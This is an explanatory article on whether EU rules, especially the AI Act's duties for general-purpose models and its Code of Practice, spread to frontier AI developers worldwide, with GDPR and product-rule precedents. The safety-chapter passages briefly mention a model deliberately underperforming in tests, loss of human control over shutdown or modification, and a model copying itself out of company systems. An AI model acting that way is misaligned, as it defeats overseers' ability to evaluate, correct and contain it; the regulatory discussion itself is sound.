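# The Brussels effect and whether EU rules for AI become global practice at frontier developers

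## What is the Brussels effect, and why does it matter for frontier AI?

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union (EU) rules beyond the EU without an international agreement requiring it. It can happen because companies follow an EU rule everywhere they do business, or because other governments pass similar laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term for rules on matters such as chemicals, food and privacy. In 2024 the EU also adopted a law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. Part of it concerns the most capable AI models, most of which come from companies in the United States and China.

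Suppose a company in San Francisco trains one large model and sells access to it around the world. The AI Act sets duties for that company because people in the EU can use the model. The company has to document how it tested the model, which severe risks it looked for, and how it would report a serious incident. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes how such a company's compliance team can prepare either a package for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere can also read and accept. The company faces a similar choice, on a larger scale, with the model itself. It can add a safeguard for everyone, add it only for Europeans, or keep the model out of Europe.

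These rules cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. They began to apply in August 2025 (Chatham House, *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025). A month earlier, the EU had published a Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they meet their duties. The code covers subjects including copyright, safety testing and incident reporting (OECD, *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice*, 2026). Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, matter most here.

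### Four meanings of one term

People use "Brussels effect" for several different things. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that writers use the expression loosely, and separates four meanings.

Extraterritorial application means that an EU law binds a foreign company because the company serves the EU market. An online shop in Chicago that sells shoes to people in France has to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, when it handles those customers' addresses. The GDPR does not govern how the shop handles its Illinois customers' data. The AI Act has similar reach. Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world once its models reach users in the EU.

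In the de facto Brussels effect, companies apply an EU rule outside the EU even though no law there requires it. According to *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), after the EU adopted REACH, a strict regulation on chemicals, large cosmetics producers such as Revlon and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to comply with it. A lipstick sold in Ohio may therefore comply with EU rules.

In the de jure effect, governments outside the EU adopt laws modelled on an EU rule. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) gives the example of Brazil's 2020 data protection law, which was inspired by the GDPR. A shop in São Paulo with no European customers now has privacy duties under Brazilian law that resemble European ones.

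Greenleaf's remaining category is international agreements and technical standards. Claussen (2026) points out in *International Regulatory Geopolitics* that USB chargers and Wi-Fi follow international standards, and governments compete to shape new ones. If the EU gets its preferences into a standard, countries indirectly accept those preferences when they adopt the standard.

These four are easy to confuse because each can lead a company outside Europe to do what an EU law prescribes. The company's reasons become clear only when one asks what would happen if it stopped selling in Europe. Scholars also define the Brussels effect differently. Greenleaf counts extraterritorial application as one of the Brussels effects, while Bradford considers it only a precondition for the effect, which starts when a company decides to apply the EU standard to its business worldwide.

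Bradford's narrower usage is more useful for judging evidence about AI. Suppose an American developer sends a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. This shows that EU law reaches companies outside the EU, but it does not yet show that anyone in India or the United States gets a different model, or that the developer has changed how it tests its models.

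### From California to Brussels

The idea behind the Brussels effect is older than the name. The political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can push standards upward, whereas critics of globalisation had long feared a "race to the bottom" in which countries weaken their rules to attract business. The last chapter of Vogel's *Trading up* (1995) called this upward push "the California effect". California has a large market and prefers strict consumer and environmental rules. A manufacturer that wants to sell there has to meet those rules, and will often find it cheaper to make everything to the strict standard than to run two production lines.

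The classic case comes from the car industry. Perkins and Neumayer (2010) recount in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* how West Germany pressed for tighter emission limits across the European Community in the 1980s. One reason was public alarm about acid rain. Another was that German carmakers already built cars that could comply, because they exported heavily to the United States, where limits were stricter. Tighter European limits would give them an advantage over some of their European rivals, which considerably strengthened the German government's support.

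It is still unclear how general the pattern is. Perkins and Neumayer tested it on a large sample of developing countries and found that those exporting cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards at home. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of pollution controls in US states between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The two findings may not conflict, because Vogel's mechanism works through products that cross borders, and much of the spending on pollution control concerns factories, which don't.

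Bradford extended the idea from American states to the world in an article, *The Brussels Effect* (2012), and a 2020 book of the same name. Vogel's followers had mostly looked for governments that raised their legal standards. Bradford argued that governments often don't, and that much of world business can run on EU rules even while other countries keep their own laws unchanged. In Bradford's account, companies would often prefer laxer rules but comply because leaving Europe would cost them more.

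### Bradford's five conditions

Many large economies make rules that don't spread beyond their borders. Bradford proposes five conditions under which a rule will spread.

Market size matters because a company will stay in Europe and adapt its product if its European sales are worth more than the cost of adapting. This incentive depends on how much of the company's own business is in Europe. Bradford's counter-example is an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. Korean and Japanese carmakers, which had many European customers, adjusted to EU rules. The directive hardly affected American carmakers, which exported almost no cars to Europe.

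Regulatory capacity means having officials who understand the industry, together with the power to punish companies that break the rules or to shut them out of the market. Without it, a company could sell in Europe and ignore the law.

Strict rules matter because a company that builds to a single standard will build to the toughest one it faces. A lenient EU rule would change nothing abroad. Until the 1980s the United States often had the toughest consumer and environmental rules, and European companies adjusted to those. Bradford also describes a mixed case, in which two jurisdictions are each stricter on different points. A company that cannot separate its markets then has to follow the stricter rule on each point, and this combination is stricter than either law alone.

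The target of the rule must also be unable to move away easily. The EU mostly regulates what people in Europe can buy, and consumers do not emigrate because a product rule is strict. Capital moves more easily, so a tax on financial transactions could send trading to other financial centres. The AI Act looks more like a consumer rule in this respect, because its duties apply to models made available in the EU. A developer does not escape them by training in another country, though it can still decline to sell to Europeans.

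Together these four conditions give the EU power only over what foreign companies do in Europe. Rules spread to the rest of the world through non-divisibility, which means that a company cannot follow one rule in the EU and another elsewhere, or cannot do so cheaply. Bradford said in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview about the book, that this condition "does the most analytical work in the theory".

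The obstacle to dividing can be cost, as with the cosmetics, or it can be legal. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so when the Commission prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the whole deal ended, although both companies were American and the US authorities had cleared it. The obstacle can also be technical, if a company has trouble isolating its European users' data from everyone else's. Some companies could divide but prefer not to, because they do not want customers elsewhere to think their interests get less care than Europeans' do.

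Other products and practices are easy to vary by region. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes to sell different versions at different prices, and an employer can pay one minimum wage in France and another in Texas. Technology can also change what is divisible. Bradford warned in 2014 that companies then unable to separate their internet services by region might learn to do so, and would have a reason to try. For frontier models, the reach of an EU duty depends heavily on whether developers can Comply with it in the EU alone or, as with the merger, must apply it everywhere.

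In Bradford's theory, governments become involved at a later stage. Exporters that have already paid to meet the EU standard have a reason to lobby for the same standard at home, so that local competitors bear the cost too. The German carmakers followed the same pattern, but the evidence for it with EU rules is thin. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) found that this route was common for American and Californian rules but had been demonstrated for only one EU regulation, an environmental management and auditing scheme.

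Governments also have other reasons to copy EU rules. A government may think the EU text is good, or the EU may promote its approach in international bodies or attach conditions to trade. Bradford adds in the interview that EU rules are detailed and exist in many languages, which helps countries whose own agencies have few experts. Siegmann and Anderljung use "Brussels effect" for any spread of EU rules, whether or not market forces cause it.

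They also treat the Brussels effect as a matter of degree. In their scheme, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market, and then whether to sell the EU-compliant version elsewhere too. It can make the second decision separately for each duty and each country. A developer might run the same risk tests on the one model it sells everywhere, but offer certain features in Europe on different terms. The AI Act could therefore have a Brussels effect for some duties and countries but not for others.

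Siegmann and Anderljung expected at least a partial effect, but they were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, before it contained duties for general-purpose models. Their way of breaking down the question applies to the final Act better than their forecast does. Bradford was also optimistic, and wrote in a 2023 book that AI was possibly "the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". Crum quotes this line but doubts it. Crum thinks AI is so uncertain a subject that governments will more likely try different approaches and borrow selectively from one another, with the EU as one participant among several. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, also expects the Act to have less influence than the GDPR had.

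### What depends on the answer

Some of the risks people fear from frontier models would cross borders. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that its developer can no longer control, endangers Europeans wherever the developer is based. A common objection to any one jurisdiction restricting dangerous AI is therefore that the risk will arise elsewhere. Europe would bear the burden of its rules, a company on another continent would build the same model without them, and nobody would be safer. Nagrath makes a related argument from the American side, that the Act's compliance costs and fines could deter investment and make it harder for the United States to keep its technological edge over China.

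A Brussels effect would weaken the objection. If the company in San Francisco assesses its model more carefully because of EU law and then sells the same model everywhere, people in Brazil and Japan also benefit. A rival that also wants European customers gains nothing by skipping the extra work. A government considering a similar law has less reason to worry about harming its own industry, because its largest companies already comply.

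The reach of the Brussels effect depends on which developers want to sell in Europe. If EU rules changed the conduct of American developers but not of Chinese ones, Nagrath's worry would become stronger. A law that works through market access also has less influence over a model that its developer never sells. The pseudonymous writer MathiasKB (2022) argued in *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* that the importance of the Brussels effect depends heavily on how AI develops. Market pressure has years to work if the danger grows gradually in widely sold products, but very little time if one laboratory makes a sudden advance.

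If EU AI rules spread worldwide, developers would be less likely to compete by cutting corners on safety, and developers and governments could gain a shared vocabulary for risks. But the EU's mistakes would spread just as easily, and the rules might slow useful progress or crowd out a better law from another country. Almada warns of regulatory "monocultures", in which many countries rely on the same concepts and so are all vulnerable to the same technological change. Crum reports a more specific criticism by Almada and Anca Radu, who think the Act protects fundamental rights badly because it uses tools borrowed from product safety law, and that worldwide adoption would export this flaw.

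Suppose a law identifies dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them, and developers later reach the same capabilities with far less. One legislature can amend its own law, but the correction will take much longer if thirty others have copied it and companies have built their procedures around it. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that the quality of the EU's rules is globally important because those rules may spread, and they urged EU policymakers to write rules that can change as AI does.

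## How far did EU privacy and product rules spread?

The GDPR is the usual example of the Brussels effect. In the spring of 2018, shortly before it took effect, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, including the United States. Brazil passed a similar law that August. Researchers have since measured parts of the GDPR's spread outside the EU, and their results are more mixed than its reputation suggests.

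### The laws that followed the GDPR

The GDPR requires businesses to have a legal justification for collecting personal data. People can ask to see their data, correct it, have it erased or take it to a competing service. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Brazil's law, in force since 2020, gives people comparable rights borrowed from the GDPR and also binds foreign companies that serve customers in Brazil. Its fines are far lower, at no more than 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, with a ceiling of 50 million reais per violation.

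The IAPP, a professional association for privacy professionals, finds a strong GDPR influence in the first comprehensive privacy laws of Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India. CEPA, a think tank that tracks the Brussels effect country by country, lists Albania, whose parliament replaced a 2008 law in December 2024 with one that declares its alignment with the GDPR.

Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, counted 172 countries with data privacy laws, but that total includes the EU's own members and laws dating back to Sweden's in 1973, decades before the GDPR. The rate of adoption is more informative. Countries adopted their first such laws at an average rate of 3.3 a year since 1973 and 5.4 a year since 2020, according to Greenleaf (2025), in *172 countries with data privacy laws*. The acceleration is consistent with a GDPR effect but doesn't prove one. A count of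 countries also misses revisions, which Greenleaf now considers more important than first-time laws. Albania's new law, for example, is a clearer case of copying than many first-time laws, but it doesn't raise the total because Albania already had a law.

The EU also rewards countries whose data protection comes close to its own by easing its restrictions on exporting personal data to them. If the European Commission has issued an "adequacy" decision, finding that a country protects personal data well enough, a French hotel chain can send its bookings to a processing centre there almost as freely as it could to Germany. Otherwise the chain usually has to put special contracts or other safeguards in place, and it remains responsible for them. This gives governments whose companies handle Europeans' data a commercial reason to bring their laws closer to the EU's.

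This incentive predates the GDPR, because the EU's 1995 privacy directive already contained the adequacy test. Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021) write in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* that getting an adequacy decision was a key concern when Canada drafted its federal privacy law. Canada passed the law in 2000, and the Commission found it adequate in December 2001.

Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, describes the adequacy talks as collaborative and disputes the common picture of the EU as a privacy police force acting alone. The United States shows how much room there is to negotiate. It had no comprehensive federal privacy law in 2023, when the Commission approved a special arrangement that lets data flow to American companies that individually promise to follow a set of privacy principles. A smaller country would probably have found it harder to get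 those terms.

The GDPR's spread probably gives too high an estimate of how far the AI Act will spread. Countries had an incentive to adopt rules like the GDPR's because personal data can flow freely from the EU to a country whose protections the European Commission deems adequate. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure, so a country that copies its rules for general-purpose models does not gain easier access to Europe for its own developers by doing so.

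### What companies did for people outside Europe

Unlike laws, most of what companies do with data is hidden, so for years the evidence for a de facto effect consisted largely of announcements like Google's and Facebook's. Facebook had announced that facial recognition would run only for people who turned it on. It kept to this in the EU, but the feature was on automatically for many American users. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also replaced its European subsidiary with an American company as the provider of its service in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Some commentators thought the main reason was to keep those users' complaints away from European enforcement.

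The most favourable larger study, Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler's *Filling the Void* (2024), compared the privacy policies of 177 firms before and after the GDPR. Three quarters of the firms used identical wording for EU and US residents, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an article and interview about the work. Many had revised their American policies in ways that suggested GDPR compliance, for example by letting users request copies of their data. Terms that cost little to honour were more likely to spread than expensive ones. Davis cautioned that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR, and that compliance was imperfect in Europe too.

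*Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) came close to the opposite conclusion. The study followed 693 website privacy policies from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were the versions American users saw on popular sites run from outside the EU, and the rest were for European users. Between April and July 2018, as the GDPR took effect in May, the American policies grew by an average of 16.7%, compared with 59.6% for the European ones. More than a third of the American policies added no new text.

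A longer policy does not necessarily give anyone more rights, so Frankenreiter also used a sample of 150 US sites whose policies coders had read and checked against nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have data erased. The policies were scored separately for American and European users. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 sites met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but only ten did for Americans. The average site met 2.98 of the nine requirements for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans.

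Pinterest's policy helps explain why the two studies differ so much. Everyone saw the same text, but it gave only users in Europe the rights to see, correct and delete their data. A researcher comparing the wording would find one worldwide policy, while a researcher comparing users' rights would find two levels of protection. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler's 75% figure is about wording, so it is compatible with a good deal of unequal treatment.

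This probably does not resolve the whole disagreement, since Davis and Marotta-Wurgler also found GDPR-style protections in policies for US residents. Frankenreiter sampled the most visited websites, while Davis and Marotta-Wurgler sampled firms from a range of markets. Some of the disagreement is also about emphasis. In Frankenreiter's sample, 44 of the 150 US sites improved their protection of Americans in 2018, while ten reduced it. That can be called a spillover, although the improvements usually fell well short of the European standard.

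The studies also provide evidence on why companies extend EU rules. If the main reason is non-divisibility, as Bradford argues, sites with a larger share of European visitors should be more likely to give everyone the same rights. Small sites should also be more likely to do so than large ones, because large companies can more easily afford the fixed costs of keeping Europeans' data separate. Frankenreiter tested both predictions on the 70 US sites that had strengthened their protections. The share of European visitors made no significant difference, and large sites were more likely than small ones to give everyone the same rights.

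Dating and adult sites were especially likely to extend the stronger rights to Americans. Frankenreiter's model put the chance at 23.5% for a typical online shop and 80.6% for a dating site of the same size. There is no obvious reason why separating customers would be more expensive for a dating site, but its customers have more reason to worry about their privacy, so promising them stronger rights may be good for business. Frankenreiter suggests another motive for the largest companies, which was to persuade American regulators that no new law was needed. These findings rest on only seventy sites, but they fit a business decision better than technical necessity.

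Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that a physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of whether a firm extended GDPR rules to Americans. They suggest that European colleagues and in-house lawyers persuade the American side of a firm to take the GDPR seriously. But some firms may have extended the rules because their lawyers thought the law might require it, which would not be a Brussels effect. The GDPR covers data handling connected with a company's European office even if the customer lives elsewhere, and in 2018 nobody knew quite how broadly courts would interpret this.

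### Behaviour behind the policies

A company can change what its privacy policy promises without changing much else, so Mahieu and colleagues tested what happened when people used their rights. In April and May 2018, nine participants in Canada and eight in the EU sent 80 requests for their personal data to airlines and social media companies. Canadian federal law had not changed, so it could not explain any improvement for Canadians.

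Twenty companies received requests from both Europe and Canada. Twelve of them sent both participants the same or a very similar answer. Of the other eight, four gave the European a better answer and four gave the Canadian a better one. The differences seemed to depend on which employee handled the request or on how persistent the customer was. United Airlines sent data to a European participant who had tried a web form, a phone call and an email address that did not work before posting a letter to headquarters. The Canadian participant gave up after sending one email.

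To see whether the GDPR had changed anything, Mahieu and colleagues combined their results with two studies from 2013. In the Canadian study, social media companies responded helpfully to one of 11 requests, compared with five of 21 in 2018. Using a statistical model that allowed for factors such as the industry and the participant's persistence, Mahieu and colleagues estimated an 82% probability that responses had improved where EU law did not apply. That leaves a sizeable chance of no improvement, and the earlier Canadian data were thin and included no airlines. Companies might also have improved for other reasons, such as social media services introducing tools for downloading one's data. But Mahieu and colleagues point out that responses improved about as much outside the reach of EU law as within it, and that companies changed their Canadian policies at the same time as their European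 ones.

Their result seems to support the Brussels effect much more than Frankenreiter's does, possibly because they chose Canada. Canadians already had a legal right to see their data, under a law written with the EU in mind. A company that improved its procedure for Europeans could also use it to meet its existing duties to Canadians. Extending the procedure to Americans in 2018 would have given most of them a right that no general privacy law provided. EU practice may spread more easily to countries whose laws are already similar, which would make it hard to separate the de facto effect from the de jure one.

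When someone opens a web page, it often contacts outside companies' servers for advertising, visitor statistics or video, which can pass on personal data. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues counted these contacts on more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They sorted the sites by location and audience, which let them isolate sites outside the EU with visitors outside the EU, where the GDPR does not apply.

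On those sites, the number of outside domains contacted fell by 2.2% just after the GDPR took effect, compared with 7.6% on EU sites with EU visitors. For domains that set cookies, the small files used to recognise a returning visitor, the falls were 3.1% and 10.4%. The change beyond the law's reach was therefore roughly 30% of the size of the change within it.

In a VoxEU summary of an earlier version of their paper, Peukert and colleagues estimated that sites with non-EU audiences were back to their previous number of outside contacts within about four months. They think websites cut back while the law was unclear, then relaxed as guidance appeared and owners saw what competitors were doing. They do not make strong causal claims, because they had no group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected. Some owners of non-EU sites may have cut back simply because they were unsure whether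 the law covered them.

### Chargers, app stores and chemicals

It is hard to tell whether a company gives all its users the same privacy protections to save money, to please customers or to follow cautious legal advice. The role of divisibility is clearer in two rules that affected Apple.

In 2022 the EU adopted a common charger directive, which requires phones, tablets and other small devices put on the EU market from 28 December 2024 to have a USB-C port if they charge by cable. Apple, whose iPhones used its own Lightning connector, had argued that such a rule would hold back innovation. In September 2023 it released the iPhone 15 with a USB-C port worldwide, although American law did not require one. Because the port is built into the phone, a separate Lightning model for other countries would have required different parts, separate stocks and two sets of accessories, for little gain.

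The iPhone's switch to USB-C is one of the clearest cases of an EU product rule spreading beyond the EU, though not a perfect one. Apple had already moved its laptops and some iPads to USB-C, and might eventually have switched the iPhone anyway. The directive may have affected when Apple made the change more than whether it did.

The same directive that changed a product worldwide also contains a duty that is much easier to confine to one region. To reduce waste, a company that sells a device with a charger must also offer it without one. When Apple launched a new MacBook Pro in October 2025, it left out the charger in the EU and Britain but included it in the United States. A company can change what goes in the box by region without redesigning the laptop.

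Apple's app store shows how far a company can separate its markets when it wants to. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, required Apple to let iPhone users install apps from stores other than its own. Apple made this possible in March 2024, but only in the EU. The phones are physically the same kind of product everywhere, but their software allows or blocks other stores based on signs of where the user is, including the country of the user's Apple account. Apple said outside stores would expose users to malware and fraud. It also earns commission on sales through its own store, so opening every iPhone to competitors could have cost it a lot. iPhone users in Japan got alternative stores in December 2025, when a Japanese law with similar aims took full effect.

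Frankenreiter's account of the economics fits both cases. A company that could split its markets applies the EU rule everywhere if running two versions would cost more than giving the stricter version to customers whose own law does not require it. With the charger, two versions would have been expensive and a single one fairly harmless. With the app store, splitting was feasible and a single worldwide rule threatened Apple's income. People who predict a Brussels effect often discuss only the cost of running two versions, but a duty that is expensive to confine to Europe can still stay there if extending it would be more expensive.

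Chemicals law mixes duties of both kinds. Besides the rules that led cosmetics companies to reformulate their products, REACH requires companies to register substances they make in the EU or import into it in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Unlike a new formula, registration with the EU agency in Helsinki does nothing by itself for customers outside Europe, although the company can reuse its test results elsewhere. South Korea and Turkey later introduced registration systems resembling the EU's, so there is a de jure effect too. However, the usual evidence about companies' conduct outside Europe comes from a handful of well-known firms. Revlon's decision shows that worldwide reformulation happens, but not how many manufacturers kept the old formula for other markets. Chemicals are therefore a weaker precedent than their frequent appearance in the literature suggests.

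The precedents suggest that the Brussels effect is partial and varies by duty, and they give some reason to distrust early announcements. Under Airbnb's American privacy policy of April 2018, users could ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, a new version offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". A researcher who checked only in 2018 would have concluded that Airbnb had extended a European right worldwide. Assessing an AI developer's promise to follow EU rules everywhere likewise requires checking which duty it covers, what users outside Europe actually get, and whether the promise is still in place a year later.

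## What does the EU require of developers of general-purpose models?

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that screens job applications, and for the general-purpose models that many of these systems run on. Chapter V covers the models. Every developer has to document its model, and developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce severe risks. The chapter states most of these duties in a sentence or two each. Two texts from July 2025 give more detail. The Commission's guidelines explain which models and companies the rules cover, and the Code of Practice explains how to comply.

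### Who has to comply

A developer has to comply if it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as offering a model as a download, through a cloud service or in a chatbot on a website. A developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market.

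Under the guidelines' rough test, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count, even if its training took ten times that much computation.

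A developer can also come under the Act through a customer. If an American developer sells a model to a Canadian software firm that builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany, the European Commission treats the American developer as the model's provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. In that case, the Canadian firm takes on the provider's duties. Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers. As a rule of thumb, they do so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

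### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 of the Act lists four duties. The developer must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give information about the model to companies that want to build on it. A firm making software for hospitals, for example, needs to know what the model does badly, partly because the firm may have duties of its own under the Act.

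Third, the developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law allows companies to copy works for data mining in some circumstances but lets authors and publishers opt out, so the developer needs a way to detect and respect those opt-outs. Finally, the developer must publish a summary of its training data that follows a template from the AI Office.

Developers of open-source models are partly exempt. They do not have to write the technical documentation, provide the information for other companies or appoint a representative in the EU, but they still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without payment, and must publish its weights, the numerical values the model learned in training. The Commission reads these conditions strictly, so a licence does not qualify if it forbids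 commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models must meet all the requirements.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Under the Act, systemic risk arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm in the EU, for instance to public health or security. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models that present systemic risk, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do something dangerous. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the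 AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and misuse.

A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to compare, so the Act uses computation as a stand-in and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By that estimate, training a model with 200 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

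The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before they start. A notice can therefore be due before the model is finished.

A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the leading ones, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards do not help its case because, in the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards to be acceptable still presents the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

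The threshold may soon cover far more companies than the drafters of the Code expected. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the European Commission to adjust the threshold. The Commission can do this without a new law, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm.

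### Models used only inside the company

Frontier developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A company could also keep a model to itself permanently, for example to help its engineers design the next one.

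If the developer later releases the model in Europe, its duties also cover the period before the release. The European Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and treats later versions by the same developer as the same model. The developer has to keep assessing risks throughout that lifecycle. Under this reading, a developer that used a new model internally for six months before releasing it in Europe would have to manage the model's systemic risks during those months.

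It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, but the Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market. They include use in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to decide which European customers to ban would probably fall under this rule.

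An earlier European Commission document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), appears to go further for the most capable models. It describes an exception for purely internal processes but excludes models with systemic risk. The passage concerns models that a developer has built into its own AI system and then supplied or put into service, so it is less clear what it means for a model that only the company's own researchers use.

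The Act leaves room for argument about whether it covers models used only inside the company that developed them. It covers companies that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Apollo Research points out in a summary of the analysis that one could conclude from this that purely internal models are outside the Act's scope. A possible answer is that employees usually use a model through an interface and with other tools, and the combination may amount to an AI system.

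Pistillo thinks the Act is best read as covering internal use unless a company develops and uses the model solely for scientific research and development, but calls this an open question. That exception could be large, since designing better AI models is one of the most important uses a laboratory might have for an unreleased model. The definition of putting a system into service also refers to use in the EU, and many frontier researchers work in California. An American company that uses a model only in the United States to build its successor has at least a respectable argument that EU law does not apply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

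### The Code's three chapters

The Code turns these general duties into specific steps. Its Transparency chapter includes a form for documenting matters such as the model's design, training data and energy use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, explains in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) that signatories keep the documentation for at least ten years. They normally have 14 days to give a company building on the model the information it needs. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish the documentation.

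Under the Copyright chapter, a signatory's web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, may not get around paywalls. They must skip sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access. Signatories also take technical measures to make the model less likely to reproduce protected works, and they give rights holders a way to complain.

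The Safety and Security chapter is much longer and applies only to models with systemic risk. It is the part that affects frontier developers most directly.

### One model from training to release

For example, a developer that has signed the Code and plans to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations notifies the Commission. Within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release, the company must have approved a safety framework, which describes how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches defined danger levels. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

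The company chooses the danger levels itself. They must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and for each risk at least one level must be higher than the model has reached. For cyberattacks, one level might be the ability to break into well-defended networks without expert help. In the framework, the company also describes the safeguards each level would require and estimates when its models will exceed the highest level reached so far.

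During training, the developer runs quick tests at points it has fixed in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation. A full assessment follows before release. Whatever else the company looks for, the assessment must cover four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack more destructive.
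- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could come about, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code requires testers to use at least as much skill in drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model, and to guard against the possibility that the model deliberately performs badly. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators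 must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found none, or the model is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed.

Suppose tests show that the model gives a novice useful help with a step in producing a pathogen. The company compares the result with its danger levels, allows a margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests, filtering its answers, or giving access only to vetted users. It then has to assess the model again and, if necessary, restrict the release or call it off. A signatory also promises not to develop the model further or use it unless the risk is acceptable.

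The weak point of this procedure is that the company sets the criteria for judging its own model. It has to justify those criteria to the AI Office, but the Code sets no common limit on acceptable risk. Two developers could therefore both follow the Code's steps and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

The minimum for security is more concrete. The company must plan for attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for threats from within, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. These security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

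A company must give the AI Office access to its model report by the day it releases the model, but it does not need the office's approval for the release. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It provides the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also describes how it has used the model to develop other models and how it intends to develop this one over the next six months. The AI Office could learn something about internal use from those descriptions, even if the Act does not cover it directly. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends a shorter one without delay.

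After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives outside evaluators free access to it. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company generally updates the report at least every six months. If the model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days from learning of the model's involvement to file a first report on the incident. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (such as the theft of the model's weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

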